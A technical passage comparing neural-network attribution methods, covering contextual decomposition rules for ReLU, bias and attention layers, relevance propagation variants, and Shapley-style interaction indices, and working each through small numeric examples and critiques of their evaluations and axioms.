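In a network without biases or max-pooling, these rules would pass β through every layer as if γ did not exist, so the group score would be the network's output when everything outside the group is zero. This is the image counterpart of giving an LSTM the phrase alone, the baseline that Jin and colleagues found hard to beat.

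The two calculations differ because of biases. A network given only one patch still adds every bias in full, even at positions the patch does not affect, whereas the rule assigns β no share of the bias where $W\beta$ is zero. Singh and colleagues compared the two on one image with VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, and found that the activations were similar in the early layers and clearly different in the later ones.

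### Why the bias and ReLU rules changed

Before arriving at these rules, Singh and colleagues extended the LSTM rules directly, averaging over orders at each ReLU. This extension did not perform well on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Fréderic Godin and colleagues independently developed a similar extension at about the same time.

Dividing the bias in proportion made the heat maps less noisy, and the new ReLU rule stopped scores from becoming unrealistically large in areas that should not influence the prediction. Together, the two changes gave sensible-looking maps with moderate values. They made little difference on the smaller networks, an LSTM for film reviews and a classifier of handwritten digits.

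The evidence for the new rules is a set of heat maps that Singh and colleagues judged by eye, for example by looking at the scores over the crane in one photograph. This is a reasonable way to catch a rule that produces absurd scores, but it is weaker evidence that the new rules divide credit correctly. A network may rely on the background, in which case a correct map would look wrong.

### One ReLU, two ways to divide it

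Suppose a ReLU receives 2 from the left half of an image and −3 from the right half, so its output is ReLU(−1) = 0. If the left half is the chosen group, the rule assigns it ReLU(2) = 2 and assigns −2 to the rest. If the right half is the chosen group, it gets ReLU(−3) = 0 and the rest also gets 0. Each split adds up to the true output of 0, but the group scores of the two halves add up to 2, even though the halves make up the whole image.

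The earlier rule averages over the two orders in which the parts can enter:

$$\beta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}) + \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1}) - \text{ReLU}(\gamma_{i-1})\big]$$

with the same formula for $\gamma_i$ after swapping β and γ. It gives the left half 1 and the right half −1, whichever of them is the chosen group.

Both rules have merits, but only the averaged rule gives the right half a negative score for turning the unit off. Under the newer rule, β cannot be negative just after a ReLU, so the scores at those units don't reflect the effect of a group that works by switching them off.

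The averaged rule, on the other hand, is symmetric, so swapping the group and the rest swaps β and γ. If every rule in a network has this property, the scores of a group and its complement always add up to the logit. The subtraction that Murdoch and colleagues used for negation then gives an interaction of zero between them by construction. The newer rule is better suited to finding interactions because it gives the two halves an interaction of 0 − 2 − 0 = −2, which reflects that one half cancels the effect of the other.

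Both rules reproduce the output exactly, and the network's arithmetic doesn't determine whether the left half contributed 2 or 1 to an output of 0, so the way they divide the output is a convention.

### Rules for attention

In a transformer, each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension $d_k$, gives an attention score. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values.

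Hsu and colleagues call their transformer version CD-T. Its general principle is that terms depending only on β go to β, and everything else goes to γ. Queries, keys and values come from linear layers, so the proportional bias rule splits them into $\beta_q + \gamma_q$, $\beta_k + \gamma_k$ and $\beta_v + \gamma_v$. The remaining steps are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta_{\text{score}} &= \beta_k^\top \beta_q / \sqrt{d_k}\\
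\gamma_{\text{score}} &= (\beta_k + \gamma_k)^\top(\beta_q + \gamma_q)/\sqrt{d_k} - \beta_{\text{score}}\\
\beta_{\text{weight}} &= \text{softmax}(\beta_{\text{score}})\\
\gamma_{\text{weight}} &= \text{softmax}(\beta_{\text{score}} + \gamma_{\text{score}}) - \beta_{\text{weight}}\\
\beta_{\text{out}} &= \beta_{\text{weight}}\,\beta_v\\
\gamma_{\text{out}} &= (\beta_{\text{weight}} + \gamma_{\text{weight}})(\beta_v + \gamma_v) - \beta_{\text{out}}
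\end{aligned}
$$

In GPT-type models, a mask removes later positions before each softmax. A final linear layer then combines the heads, and its decomposition again uses the proportional bias rule.

A hypothetical attention head with two positions illustrates these equations. Its relevant scores are (ln 3, 0) and its full scores are (0, 0). Its relevant values are (4, 0) and its full values are (4, 2), so the second position's value comes entirely from outside the group. The softmax of the relevant scores gives weights of ¾ and ¼, so $\beta = ¾ \times 4 + ¼ \times 0 = 3$. The full scores give each position a weight of ½, so the head's output is $½ \times 4 + ½ \times 2 = 3$. Therefore γ = 0, although the second position contributes 1 to the output.

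Here γ is zero because two effects cancel. Inputs outside the group add 1 through the second position's value, but they also lower the weight on the first position from ¾ to ½, which subtracts ¼ × 4 = 1. A reader who sees only γ = 0 would wrongly conclude that the rest of the text played no part in this head.

Applying the softmax to the relevant scores alone can also credit the group with attention it did not produce. If the group contributes nothing to the attention scores, $\beta_{\text{score}}$ is zero everywhere, so the softmax gives every position the same weight, and these uniform weights are assigned to β. The sigmoid raised a similar problem in the LSTM, where σ(0) is ½, but that value could be assigned to the bias.

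Hsu and colleagues describe their equations as free of approximations, which is true of the sum of β and γ. They also report that the values can become unstable after many steps, especially where β and γ have opposite signs. To counter this, they set one of the two to 0 and the other to their sum. This would turn both the 2 and the −2 from the ReLU example into 0, which leaves the activation unchanged but removes the group's score at that unit.

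### The first version and its user study

An earlier paper uses the same name, CD-T, for different rules. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, leave the attention weights whole and split only the values:

$$\beta_{\text{out}} = \sum_j \alpha_j \beta_{v,j}, \qquad \gamma_{\text{out}} = \sum_j \alpha_j \gamma_{v,j}$$

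where $\alpha_j$ is the actual weight on position $j$. In the example above this gives β = 2 and γ = 1, which matches what each position supplied. They chose this rule because it was easier to implement and produced reliable results. They also used the averaged ReLU rule that Singh and colleagues had abandoned for image networks. So a "CD-T score" can mean quite different things depending on the version.

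Keeping the attention weights whole gives no credit to a word that matters only because it changes where a head attends. The later equations can give it some credit, but they introduce the cancellations and uniform weights just described.

The first paper includes a user study of word- and phrase-level explanations. The participants were eleven graduate students from the institution where the work was done, all with a research background in machine learning. They looked at explanations of BERT models trained on film reviews and on AGNews, a set of news items on four topics. The comparison methods were SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input.

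In one task, participants saw explanations from two models and had to pick the more accurate model. The weaker model was a copy with 5% or 10% of its weights shuffled, which cut accuracy from 92.4% to 60.9% on film reviews and from 95.1% to 66.7% on news. Participants did better with CD-T than with SHAP or LIME, with which they scored close to or slightly below chance. They did about as well with integrated gradients as with CD-T on film reviews, and better with integrated gradients on news.

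In the other task, participants ranked the four methods by how much each led them to trust the accurate model. CD-T's average rank was 2.1 (1 is best), ahead of SHAP and LIME and similar to or slightly better than integrated gradients.

The study had eleven participants, so small differences between methods mean little. It suggests that CD-T is more useful to readers than two popular methods, but it gives no clear reason to prefer CD-T to integrated gradients, which is older and simpler. It also tested rules that the later version replaced, so it does not show whether the later attention equations produce usable explanations. Trust rankings are also weak evidence, because people may trust an explanation that matches their own reading of the sentence even when the network worked differently.

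### Relevance propagation

Other researchers have written their own rules for the same layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the logit as the "relevance" of the output and passes it down layer by layer until every input has a share. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give the rule for linear layers as

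$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the upper layer, $z_i w_{ij}$ is input $i$'s contribution to that unit, and $z_j$ is the unit's total, including its bias. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Each input receives a share of $R_j$ proportional to its contribution.

In the earlier bias example, two parts contributed 3 and −1 and the bias was 2, for a total of 4. If the unit's relevance is also 4, the parts get 3 and −1, and the remaining 2 stays with the bias. The input scores therefore add up exactly to the logit only if all biases are zero. Contextual decomposition instead divides the bias between the parts, giving them 4.5 and −0.5. These scores add up to the total, but they include credit that came from no input.

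At an activation function such as the ReLU, relevance passes through unchanged. Transformers need further rules because they multiply attention weights by values and normalise vectors. Layer normalisation divides a vector by its standard deviation, which depends on every input. In 2022, Ameen Ali and colleagues extended relevance propagation to transformers by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. In the attention example, the two positions then get 2 and 1, as in the first version of CD-T.

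Singh and colleagues' decomposition rules do not include normalisation, which, like self-attention, is not linear. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless write that self-attention was the only transformer module that earlier rules did not cover. The choice of how to handle normalisation can affect the scores.

AttnLRP, a 2024 variant of relevance propagation by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues, propagates relevance through the attention weights instead of treating them as constants. When two activations are multiplied, it assigns half of the relevance to each. It then passes the attention weights' half through the softmax using gradient times input, so the queries and keys that produced the weights can also receive relevance.

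The two-position example is an extreme case for this rule, because half of the head's output reaches no input. The products are 2 and 1, so the values get 1 and 0.5, and the attention weights get the other 1.5. That 1.5 is lost because the full attention scores are both 0, and a gradient multiplied by an input of 0 is 0. Arras and colleagues defend this loss by noting that a softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero, so the missing relevance can be seen as belonging to a kind of bias. The later CD-T equations put this same surplus into β.

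### DecompX and DePass

Forward methods can use more than two parts. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) splits the vector at every position into one part per input token and carries all the parts through a BERT-type model to the classifier. A single pass then gives a score for every token and every class. Contextual decomposition stores only two parts but needs a separate pass for each group it scores.

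DecompX keeps the attention weights and the standard deviation fixed. It replaces each activation function $f$ with a straight line through the origin and the point the network reached, so the slope is $f(x)/x$, and applies that slope to every part. For the ReLU with parts 2 and −3, the slope is 0/(−1) = 0 and both parts get 0, which is a third answer for the same unit. With parts 3 and −2, the output and the slope are both 1, so the parts stay 3 and −2, whereas the averaged rule gives 2 and −1. Relevance propagation gives the same result as DecompX here, since it passes the relevance of 1 through the ReLU and then divides it in the proportion 3 to −2.

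The line rule assumes that $f(0) = 0$ and that $f$ never decreases. GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU used in BERT, does not quite meet the second assumption. Modarressi and colleagues ignore this because the values involved are small. They also say that a more complex rule, with a different slope for each part, might capture such functions more accurately but would need more justification.

DecompX also needs a convention for dividing biases among tokens. It gives token $k$ a share of the bias vector proportional to $|b \cdot z_k|$, where $z_k$ is the token's part of the vector being decomposed. With a single unit, this matches Singh and colleagues' rule and gives 4.5 and −0.5 in the earlier example. With longer vectors, the two rules differ because DecompX gives each token one share of the whole bias vector, while Singh and colleagues compute a separate share for each unit.

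Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, apply a similar forward pass to GPT-type models. The parts can be tokens, attention heads, neurons or directions in the network's internal space. DePass fixes the attention weights, the normalisation scale and the output of each neuron in the multi-layer perceptron. It then divides each neuron's output among the parts with a softmax over what they contributed to its input, $a_1, a_2, \dots$:

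$$\text{share}_m = \frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}}$$

For parts of 3 and −2, the softmax shares are 0.993 and 0.007. The second part lowers the neuron's input but still gets a small positive share of the output, because softmax values are always positive.

| Method | Keeps fixed | Splits | Scores in the attention example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T, first version | Attention weights | Values, into group and rest | 2 and 1 |
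| CD-T, later version | Nothing in the attention step | Queries, keys, values and attention weights, into group and rest | 3 and 0 |
| Relevance propagation | Attention weights, normalisation scale | The logit, backwards, among all activations | 2 and 1 |
| AttnLRP | Nothing in the attention step | The logit, backwards, with half of each product going to the attention weights | 1 and 0.5 |
| DecompX | Attention weights, normalisation scale, slope of each activation function | The vector at each position, by input token | 2 and 1 |
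| DePass | Attention weights, normalisation scale, output of each neuron | The vector at each position, into any chosen parts | 2 and 1 |

### Scores for phrases under these rules

Relevance propagation scores a phrase by summing its words' scores. The interaction it assigns to "not" and "good" is therefore always zero, however strongly the two words interact in the network. DecompX is almost the same, since everything except its bias rule is additive when the quantities it treats as fixed are held constant. Both methods may score single words in context well, but neither provides the separate phrase scores that contextual decomposition was designed for.

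DePass is not additive, so merging tokens changes their combined score. In the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the fragments "Catal" and "onia" get 6.16 and 1.27, which sum to 7.43. When Hong and colleagues treat the word as one part from the start, it gets 6.38. The difference of about −1 is not necessarily an interaction between the fragments.

The softmax rule can produce such differences even without an interaction, though. Suppose three tokens each add 1 to the input of a ReLU neuron. All the contributions are positive, so the neuron adds them up and there is no interaction. The rule gives two of the tokens two thirds of the output in total if they are treated separately, but 73% if they are merged into one part that adds 2.

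Hong and colleagues say that their softmax rule has a "heuristic origin" and tested it against two alternatives. They masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in factual prompts and measured the change in the probability that Llama-2-7B gave the correct answer. The average change was 80.8% with the softmax rule, 64.8% with shares based on each part's distance from the lowest one, and 59.4% with a linear division. This is a better way to choose a rule than looking at heat maps, because it checks the scores against what the model does when its input changes. But it only tests whether a rule finds the most important tokens. A rule can rank tokens well and still get the sizes of their contributions wrong, and those sizes are needed to calculate an interaction.

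## Competing definitions of an interaction between inputs

The interaction scores in the 2018 negation test came from subtracting one group score from another. Other researchers define interactions from a model's outputs on altered inputs, without splitting any layer. Their definitions agree for two inputs but differ for three.

### A group's effect and its interaction

Suppose a sentiment model gives the following invented outputs, where a baseline replaces any missing word:

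| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not" and "good" | −1.5 |

The group's effect is −1.5. Subtracting the separate effects of the two words leaves an interaction of −1.5 − (−0.5) − 2 = −3.

The Shapley values divide the group's effect between the words. "Not" changes the output by −0.5 if it is added first and by −3.5 if it is added after "good", so its Shapley value is the average, −2. "Good" changes the output by 2 if it is added first and by −1 if it is added after "not", so its Shapley value is 0.5. Each word's value equals its effect on its own plus half of the interaction.

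A group's effect and its interaction can have opposite signs. Suppose "bad" and "awful" have effects of −2 each and −3 together. The pair's effect is negative, but its interaction is +1, because the second word adds less than it would on its own. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use this pair to argue that an interaction score is the wrong number to show someone who wants to know what a phrase contributed. Contextual decomposition distinguishes a phrase's contribution from the interaction between its words.

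### Möbius coefficients and three indices

Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present, and $d$ for the number of inputs. The Möbius coefficient of a set is

$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The coefficient of a set $S$ measures what the whole set adds beyond the contributions of all its smaller subsets. The coefficients of all subsets of $S$ sum exactly to $v(S)$. In the "not good" example, the coefficients are −0.5 for "not", 2 for "good" and −3 for the pair. The multiplied-out function for "not very good" was also an expansion of this kind, with coefficients 2, 1, −4 and −2. Subtracting the outputs for "not" and "very good" from the output for that full phrase gives −3 − 0 − 3 = −6, which is the sum of −4 and −2, the two coefficients for terms that involve both parts.

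A sentence of 20 words has more than a million Möbius coefficients, so most methods report scores only for single inputs and pairs. (Fourier coefficients give another exact expansion, which suits searches among hundreds of inputs.) The methods differ in how they fit the larger interactions into this short list. They build on the discrete derivative, which for a pair is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

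This is the same subtraction as before, but with the inputs in $T$ also present. For a larger set $S$, the terms alternate in sign in the same way.

The **Shapley interaction index**, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens put on an axiomatic footing in 1999, averages the discrete derivative over contexts:

$$I^{\text{Sh}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|S|-|T|)!}{(d-|S|+1)!}\, \Delta_S v(T)$$

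Here $N$ is the set of all inputs. The weights correspond to treating the group as one player, putting all players in a random order, and computing the derivative with the players that come before the group.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, first fix a maximum group size $k$. Sets smaller than $k$ get their Möbius coefficients, and sets of size $k$ get

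$$I^{\text{ST}}(S) = \frac{k}{d} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{d-1}{|T|}}$$

In effect, the **Shapley-Taylor index** divides every interaction larger than $k$ equally among the sets of size $k$ inside it.

**Faith-Shap** turns the problem into curve fitting. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, look for scores $E_T$, for sets of up to $\ell$ inputs, whose sums come as close as possible to the model's output on every subset:

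$$\min_E \sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\, |T| \le \ell} E_T\Big)^2$$

The weights are $\mu(S) \propto (d-1)/\big[\binom{d}{|S|}|S|(d-|S|)\big]$ for every subset $S$ except the empty set and the full input, where the fit must be exact. With $\ell = 1$, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

All of these give "not good" an interaction of −3, but they score the single words differently. The Shapley interaction index gives each word its Shapley value, and these values already include the interaction. Its scores of −2, 0.5 and −3 therefore add up to −4.5, although the phrase changed the output by only −1.5. With a maximum size of two, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap give −0.5, 2 and −3, which add up to −1.5.

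### Three inputs that only work together

Now take a function that is 1 when three inputs are all present and 0 otherwise. No pair does anything without the third input. The scores are:

| Definition | Each input | Each pair | All three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction, up to pairs | 1/3 | 1/2 | – | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order two | 0 | 1/3 | – | 1 |
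| Faith-Shap, order two | −1/6 | 1/2 | – | 1 |

For a pair of inputs, the discrete derivative is 0 when the third input is absent and 1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index weights these two contexts equally, so the pair gets 1/2. The Shapley-Taylor index weights them 2/3 and 1/3, so the pair gets 1/3.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions. Its pair scores total 3/2 for a product of three inputs, and $n/2$ for a product of $n$ inputs. Subtracting half of each pair score from each member's Shapley value corrects the total, but in the three-input case it gives each input 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, a negative effect for an input that never lowers the output. (Their paper's arithmetic gives −1/3, but its formula yields −1/6.) They regard such negative values as a flaw, but Faith-Shap produces the same corrected scores as the best fit to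 the function's outputs.

Both sets of scores must contain some error, because scores for single inputs and pairs cannot reproduce a three-way effect. The Shapley-Taylor scores are correct for one input but predict 1/3 for two inputs, where the true output is 0. The Faith-Shap scores are off by 1/6 for every combination of one or two inputs, so their total squared error is half that of the Shapley-Taylor scores.

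The Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap disagree sharply on the majority function, which is 1 when at least two of three inputs are present. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3 and each input 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues find this reasonable, because a majority depends on inputs acting together. Applying the Faith-Shap formula gives each input 1/3 and each pair 0. A user would conclude from the Shapley-Taylor scores that the function consists entirely of pairwise interactions, and from the Faith-Shap scores that it has none.

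Tsai and colleagues argue for Faith-Shap with the example of a team of 11 people. Each person contributes 1, but a person working alone achieves nothing, and friction within each pair subtracts 0.1 from the team's output. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each person 0 because that value depends only on what the person achieves alone. The team's total of 5.5 then has to come from the 55 pairs, so each pair gets +0.1 even though friction within pairs lowers the output. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, much closer to the 1 and −0.1 used to construct the example.

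Axioms alone do not settle the matter. For single inputs, four requirements determine the Shapley value uniquely:

- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.
- Symmetry: interchangeable inputs get equal scores.
- Dummy: an input that never affects the output gets zero.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total change in output.

For pairs and larger sets, many indices meet all four, so each proposal needs a further condition. Dhamdhere and colleagues require that an interaction among many inputs never contributes to the scores of sets below the maximum size. Tsai and colleagues require the scores to fit the model's output well on all subsets of the inputs. The second condition is more useful for predicting what happens when words are removed from a sentence, but it makes it harder to read a word's score as its effect in isolation.

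Dhamdhere and colleagues also tried their index on a convolutional network trained on film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation produced an interaction equal to 0.778 of the total change in the score. The number of model runs needed for an exact calculation doubles with every extra word, so they first used integrated gradients to pick a few influential words and searched for interactions only among those. This shortcut could miss a word like "very" in the earlier toy example, which took part in two interactions but had an integrated gradients score of only −0.17.

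### Integrated Hessians

The indices so far switch inputs on and off. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, work with gradients instead. Integrated gradients gives input $i$ a score, and this score is itself a function of all the inputs. Applying integrated gradients to that function shows how much input $j$ contributes to the score of $i$. For two different inputs, the result is

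$$\text{IH}_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

where α and β are positions along the path from the baseline. (This β has nothing to do with the relevant part in contextual decomposition.) The name comes from the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives.

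The outputs for "not good" fit the smooth function $f = -0.5n + 2g - 3ng$. Its mixed second derivative is −3 everywhere and the average of αβ is ¼, so $\text{IH}_{ng}$ is −0.75. Integrated Hessians counts the pair in both directions, for a total of −1.5, which is half of the −3 interaction. The other half goes to the single-word terms, which become −1.25 for "not" and 1.25 for "good" instead of −0.5 and 2. This example shows that Integrated Hessians and the Shapley-Taylor index can give different values even for a plain product, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the first as a continuous analogue of the second.

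Janizek and colleagues present their method as independent of architecture, but it relies on second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network because the network is piecewise linear. The method therefore gives zero for every interaction between inputs unless one first replaces the ReLUs with a smooth function.

### Which word changes which

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, also explain one attribution with another, but they keep input $i$ present throughout. They treat the score of $i$ as the payoff of a game that the other inputs play, and compute the Shapley value of each player $j$:

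$$\varphi_{j \to i} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{\phi_i(S \cup \{i,j\}) - \phi_i(S \cup \{i\})}{(d-1)\binom{d-2}{|S|}}$$

$\phi_i(S)$ is the score that an attribution method gives to $i$ when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The score $i$ gets when no other inputs are present counts as its individual effect.

With Shapley values as the underlying scores, "good" gets 2 on its own and 0.5 next to "not", so the effect of "not" on "good" is −1.5. The effect of "good" on "not" is also −1.5, since the score of "not" falls from −0.5 to −2. The two effects add up to −3, and the single words keep their own effects of 2 and −0.5. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the two directed effects always add up to the Shapley-Taylor score of order two, so this score measures how much two inputs change each other's Shapley values.

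The framework also works with other attribution methods, but the size of an interaction depends on which one is used. Gradient times input gives "good" a score of 2 alone and −1 in the phrase, a change of −3. The score of "not" also changes by −3. The total is −6 because gradient times input assigns the whole interaction to each word.

The direction of an interaction can also depend on the attribution method. For the term $x_1 x_2^2$, Shapley values give equal effects in both directions. Gradient times input makes the effect of $x_1$ on the score of $x_2$ twice as large as the reverse, because differentiating the square produces a factor of 2. An arrow from one word to another therefore reflects the attribution method as well as the model, and it may not match the order in which the network combines the words.

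The most concrete evidence for meta-attributions comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Baniecki and colleagues put four photographs in a grid, gave the model a caption naming objects in them, and measured how much of the explanation linked each word to the right photograph. When the caption named all four objects, ordinary attention maps scored 0.25, which is chance level, an existing method for finding interactions in such models scored 0.79, and the extension of attention maps to meta-attributions scored 0.90. Baniecki and colleagues describe their analysis of language models as a qualitative look at a few prompts, and say that a rigorous comparison would need tests of faithfulness.

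### Archipelago

Tsang and colleagues take a different route in their method, Archipelago. They use interactions only to decide which inputs belong together, and then report each group's effect. The score of a group $I$ is

$$\phi(I) = f(x_I + x'_{\setminus I}) - f(x')$$

In this formula, the inputs in the group keep their actual values and baseline values replace all others. The score for "not good" is −1.5. The method is nearly the same as Jin and colleagues' phrase-alone baseline, except that placeholder tokens fill the rest of the sentence.

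To find the groups, Archipelago tests every pair of inputs in two contexts, once with all other inputs absent and once with all of them present. For text and images its detection score is

$$\bar\omega_{ij} = \tfrac12\Big[\big(\Delta_{ij}v(\varnothing)\big)^2 + \big(\Delta_{ij}v(N \setminus \{i,j\})\big)^2\Big]$$

"Not good" has no other words, so both contexts give (−3)² = 9. In the function that needs all three inputs, each pair gets ½(0 + 1) = ½. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs, so all three inputs form one group with a score of 1. Squaring also keeps values of opposite sign from canceling, as they can in the Shapley interaction index. In the three-input majority function, each pair's derivative is 1 in one context and −1 in the other, so the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, while Archipelago gives every pair 1.

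The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of inputs, far more slowly than if all combinations were tested. This saving relies on the assumption that large interactions do not depend on a mixture of present and absent inputs. Tsang and colleagues consider such mixtures unlikely because a blank token has no meaning. The assumption fails for a majority function of five inputs. The derivative for every pair is 0 both when the other three inputs are absent and when they are present, so Archipelago finds no interactions. It then gives each input a score of 0, although the output is 1.

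### How Archipelago performed

Tsang and colleagues first tested interaction detection on four artificial functions with 40 inputs and known interactions. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 when every interacting pair ranks above every non-interacting pair and 0.5 for random ranking. Archipelago scored 1.0 on all four. The Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices scored 1.0 on a function made of products and between 0.50 and 0.53 on the other three.

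Those other functions contain conditions that hold only when up to 20 inputs have particular values. If each input is present half the time, the 18 inputs other than a given pair in a 20-input condition are all present in about one of every 262,000 random draws, so random sampling is a poor way to find the condition. Archipelago, by contrast, always checks the complete input. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that the rival methods were not designed for these contexts, so the result mainly confirms that the detection step does what its formula implies.

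They then compared group scores with human labels. The models were a BERT classifier of film reviews and ResNet152, an image classifier. For text they reused Jin and colleagues' comparisons with linear word coefficients and human phrase ratings. For images, the scores had to identify the segments that belong to the predicted class. The table gives correlations for text and AUC for images:

| Method | Words | Phrases | Image segments |
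|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of the group | 0.427 | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.568 | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.128 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.168 | −0.018 | 0.530 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.754 | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Contextual decomposition, sampling version | 0.709 | 0.742 | – |
| Sampling occlusion | 0.768 | 0.794 | – |
| Archipelago | 0.809 | 0.836 | 0.919 |

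Jin and colleagues developed both sampling methods. One is a context-averaged version of contextual decomposition, and the other, sampling occlusion, removes a phrase while varying the words around it. The comparison includes neither the original rules of Murdoch and colleagues nor the convolutional rules, so the image result is not evidence about contextual decomposition.

The figures cover only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores, so the methods are tested on different sets of phrases. Tsang and colleagues report similar results with other cut-offs. A larger concern is that the text tests favour scores that ignore the rest of the sentence, as Archipelago's do. The phrase-alone baseline had already shown this.

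In the earlier example, "bad" and "awful" have a positive interaction, so a correct interaction score would disagree with the human rating. This explains the low phrase scores of the interaction indices. The test supports the argument that interaction scores make poor group scores, but it does not show whether they measure interaction well. Testing that would require networks whose true interactions are known, such as those trained on formal languages.

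### The axiomatic objection

A table in the 2021 review by Tsang and colleagues marks contextual decomposition as failing all six of the review's axioms for interaction methods. Two of the review's three authors had developed Archipelago, the only method in the table that passes all six. A footnote that apparently belongs to the row for contextual decomposition reads "The authors do not show the applicability of axioms". A failing mark may therefore mean that nobody has proved the property, rather than that someone has disproved it. Other entries are also doubtful. The table marks the Shapley-Taylor index as failing linearity and symmetry, but Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that it satisfies both, at least for inputs that are either present or absent.

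Contextual decomposition gets a cross for completeness, even though β + γ equals the logit exactly in every run, because the review applies the term to the scores of separate groups. If someone divides a sentence into groups and scores each one, the scores should add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Contextual decomposition does not guarantee this. With Singh and colleagues' rule, the two halves of an image that fed 2 and −3 into a ReLU got scores of 2 and 0, but the output was 0. The older averaged rule gives the right total for any group and its complement, but not always for three groups. If three groups feed 1, 1 and −1 into a ReLU, their scores are 1, 1 and −½, which add up to 1.5, but the output is 1.

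Archipelago's formula would fail in the same way if applied to arbitrary groups. "Not" and "good" get −0.5 and 2 separately, which total 1.5 instead of −1.5. The method is complete only because it merges interacting inputs before scoring them, and the proof requires it to find every interaction. For their illustrations, Tsang and colleagues merged only the top three pairs in a text and the top five in an image, so the guarantee does not cover those explanations. Completeness for single words would also be undesirable in a method that finds interactions by subtraction, because the interaction between "not" and "good" would then always be zero.

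The set attribution axiom, which Tsang and colleagues introduced with Archipelago, raises a better objection. If a model is a sum of functions that share no inputs, each set of inputs should get the value of its own function. Their counterexample to contextual decomposition uses ReLU(x₂) + 1 as one of these functions. It is never zero, and the axiom covers only functions that reach zero somewhere. The objection survives a small repair, though. Take

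$$f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3 + 1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1$$

which is 0 when all inputs are 0. If all inputs are 1, then $x_1$ and $x_3$ together raise the output by 2 and $x_2$ raises it by 1. Contextual decomposition divides the final bias of −1 in the proportion 3 to 1, and so assigns 2.25 and 0.75. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ rise to 3, the score of $x_2$ goes up to 0.875, even though $x_2$ does not interact with them.

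### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed implementation invariance along with integrated gradients. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input also get the same attributions. Archipelago satisfies this requirement because it computes its scores only from outputs. A layer-by-layer method also uses intermediate values, which can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

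The function $x_1 + x_2 + 2$ is enough to show this. A network can add everything in one unit, or it can add the 2 to one of the inputs in a first layer and sum the results in a second. With $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = -1$, the proportional bias rule gives:

| Where the network adds the 2 | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| In the unit that sums both inputs | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| To $x_1$, before the sum | 5 | −1 |
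| To $x_2$, before the sum | 3 | 1 |

The scores add up to the output of 4 in every row, but the score of $x_2$ changes sign even though all three networks compute the same function. Archipelago with a baseline of zero gives scores of 3 and −1 for each network, which add up to 2, the change from the baseline output.

The same bias is enough to break three more of the axioms:

- Symmetry fails if both inputs are 1 and the network adds the 2 to $x_1$ first. The scores are then 3 and 1, although the function treats the inputs alike.
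- Linearity fails because the separate models $x_1 + 2$ and $x_2$ give scores of 5 and −1, but a network that adds everything in one unit gives 4.5 and −0.5.
- Sensitivity includes the requirement that an input with no effect on the output gets a score of zero. Suppose one unit computes $x_1 + x_2 + 2$, another computes $-x_2$, and the output is their sum. The output no longer depends on $x_2$, but $x_2$ gets a score of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5.

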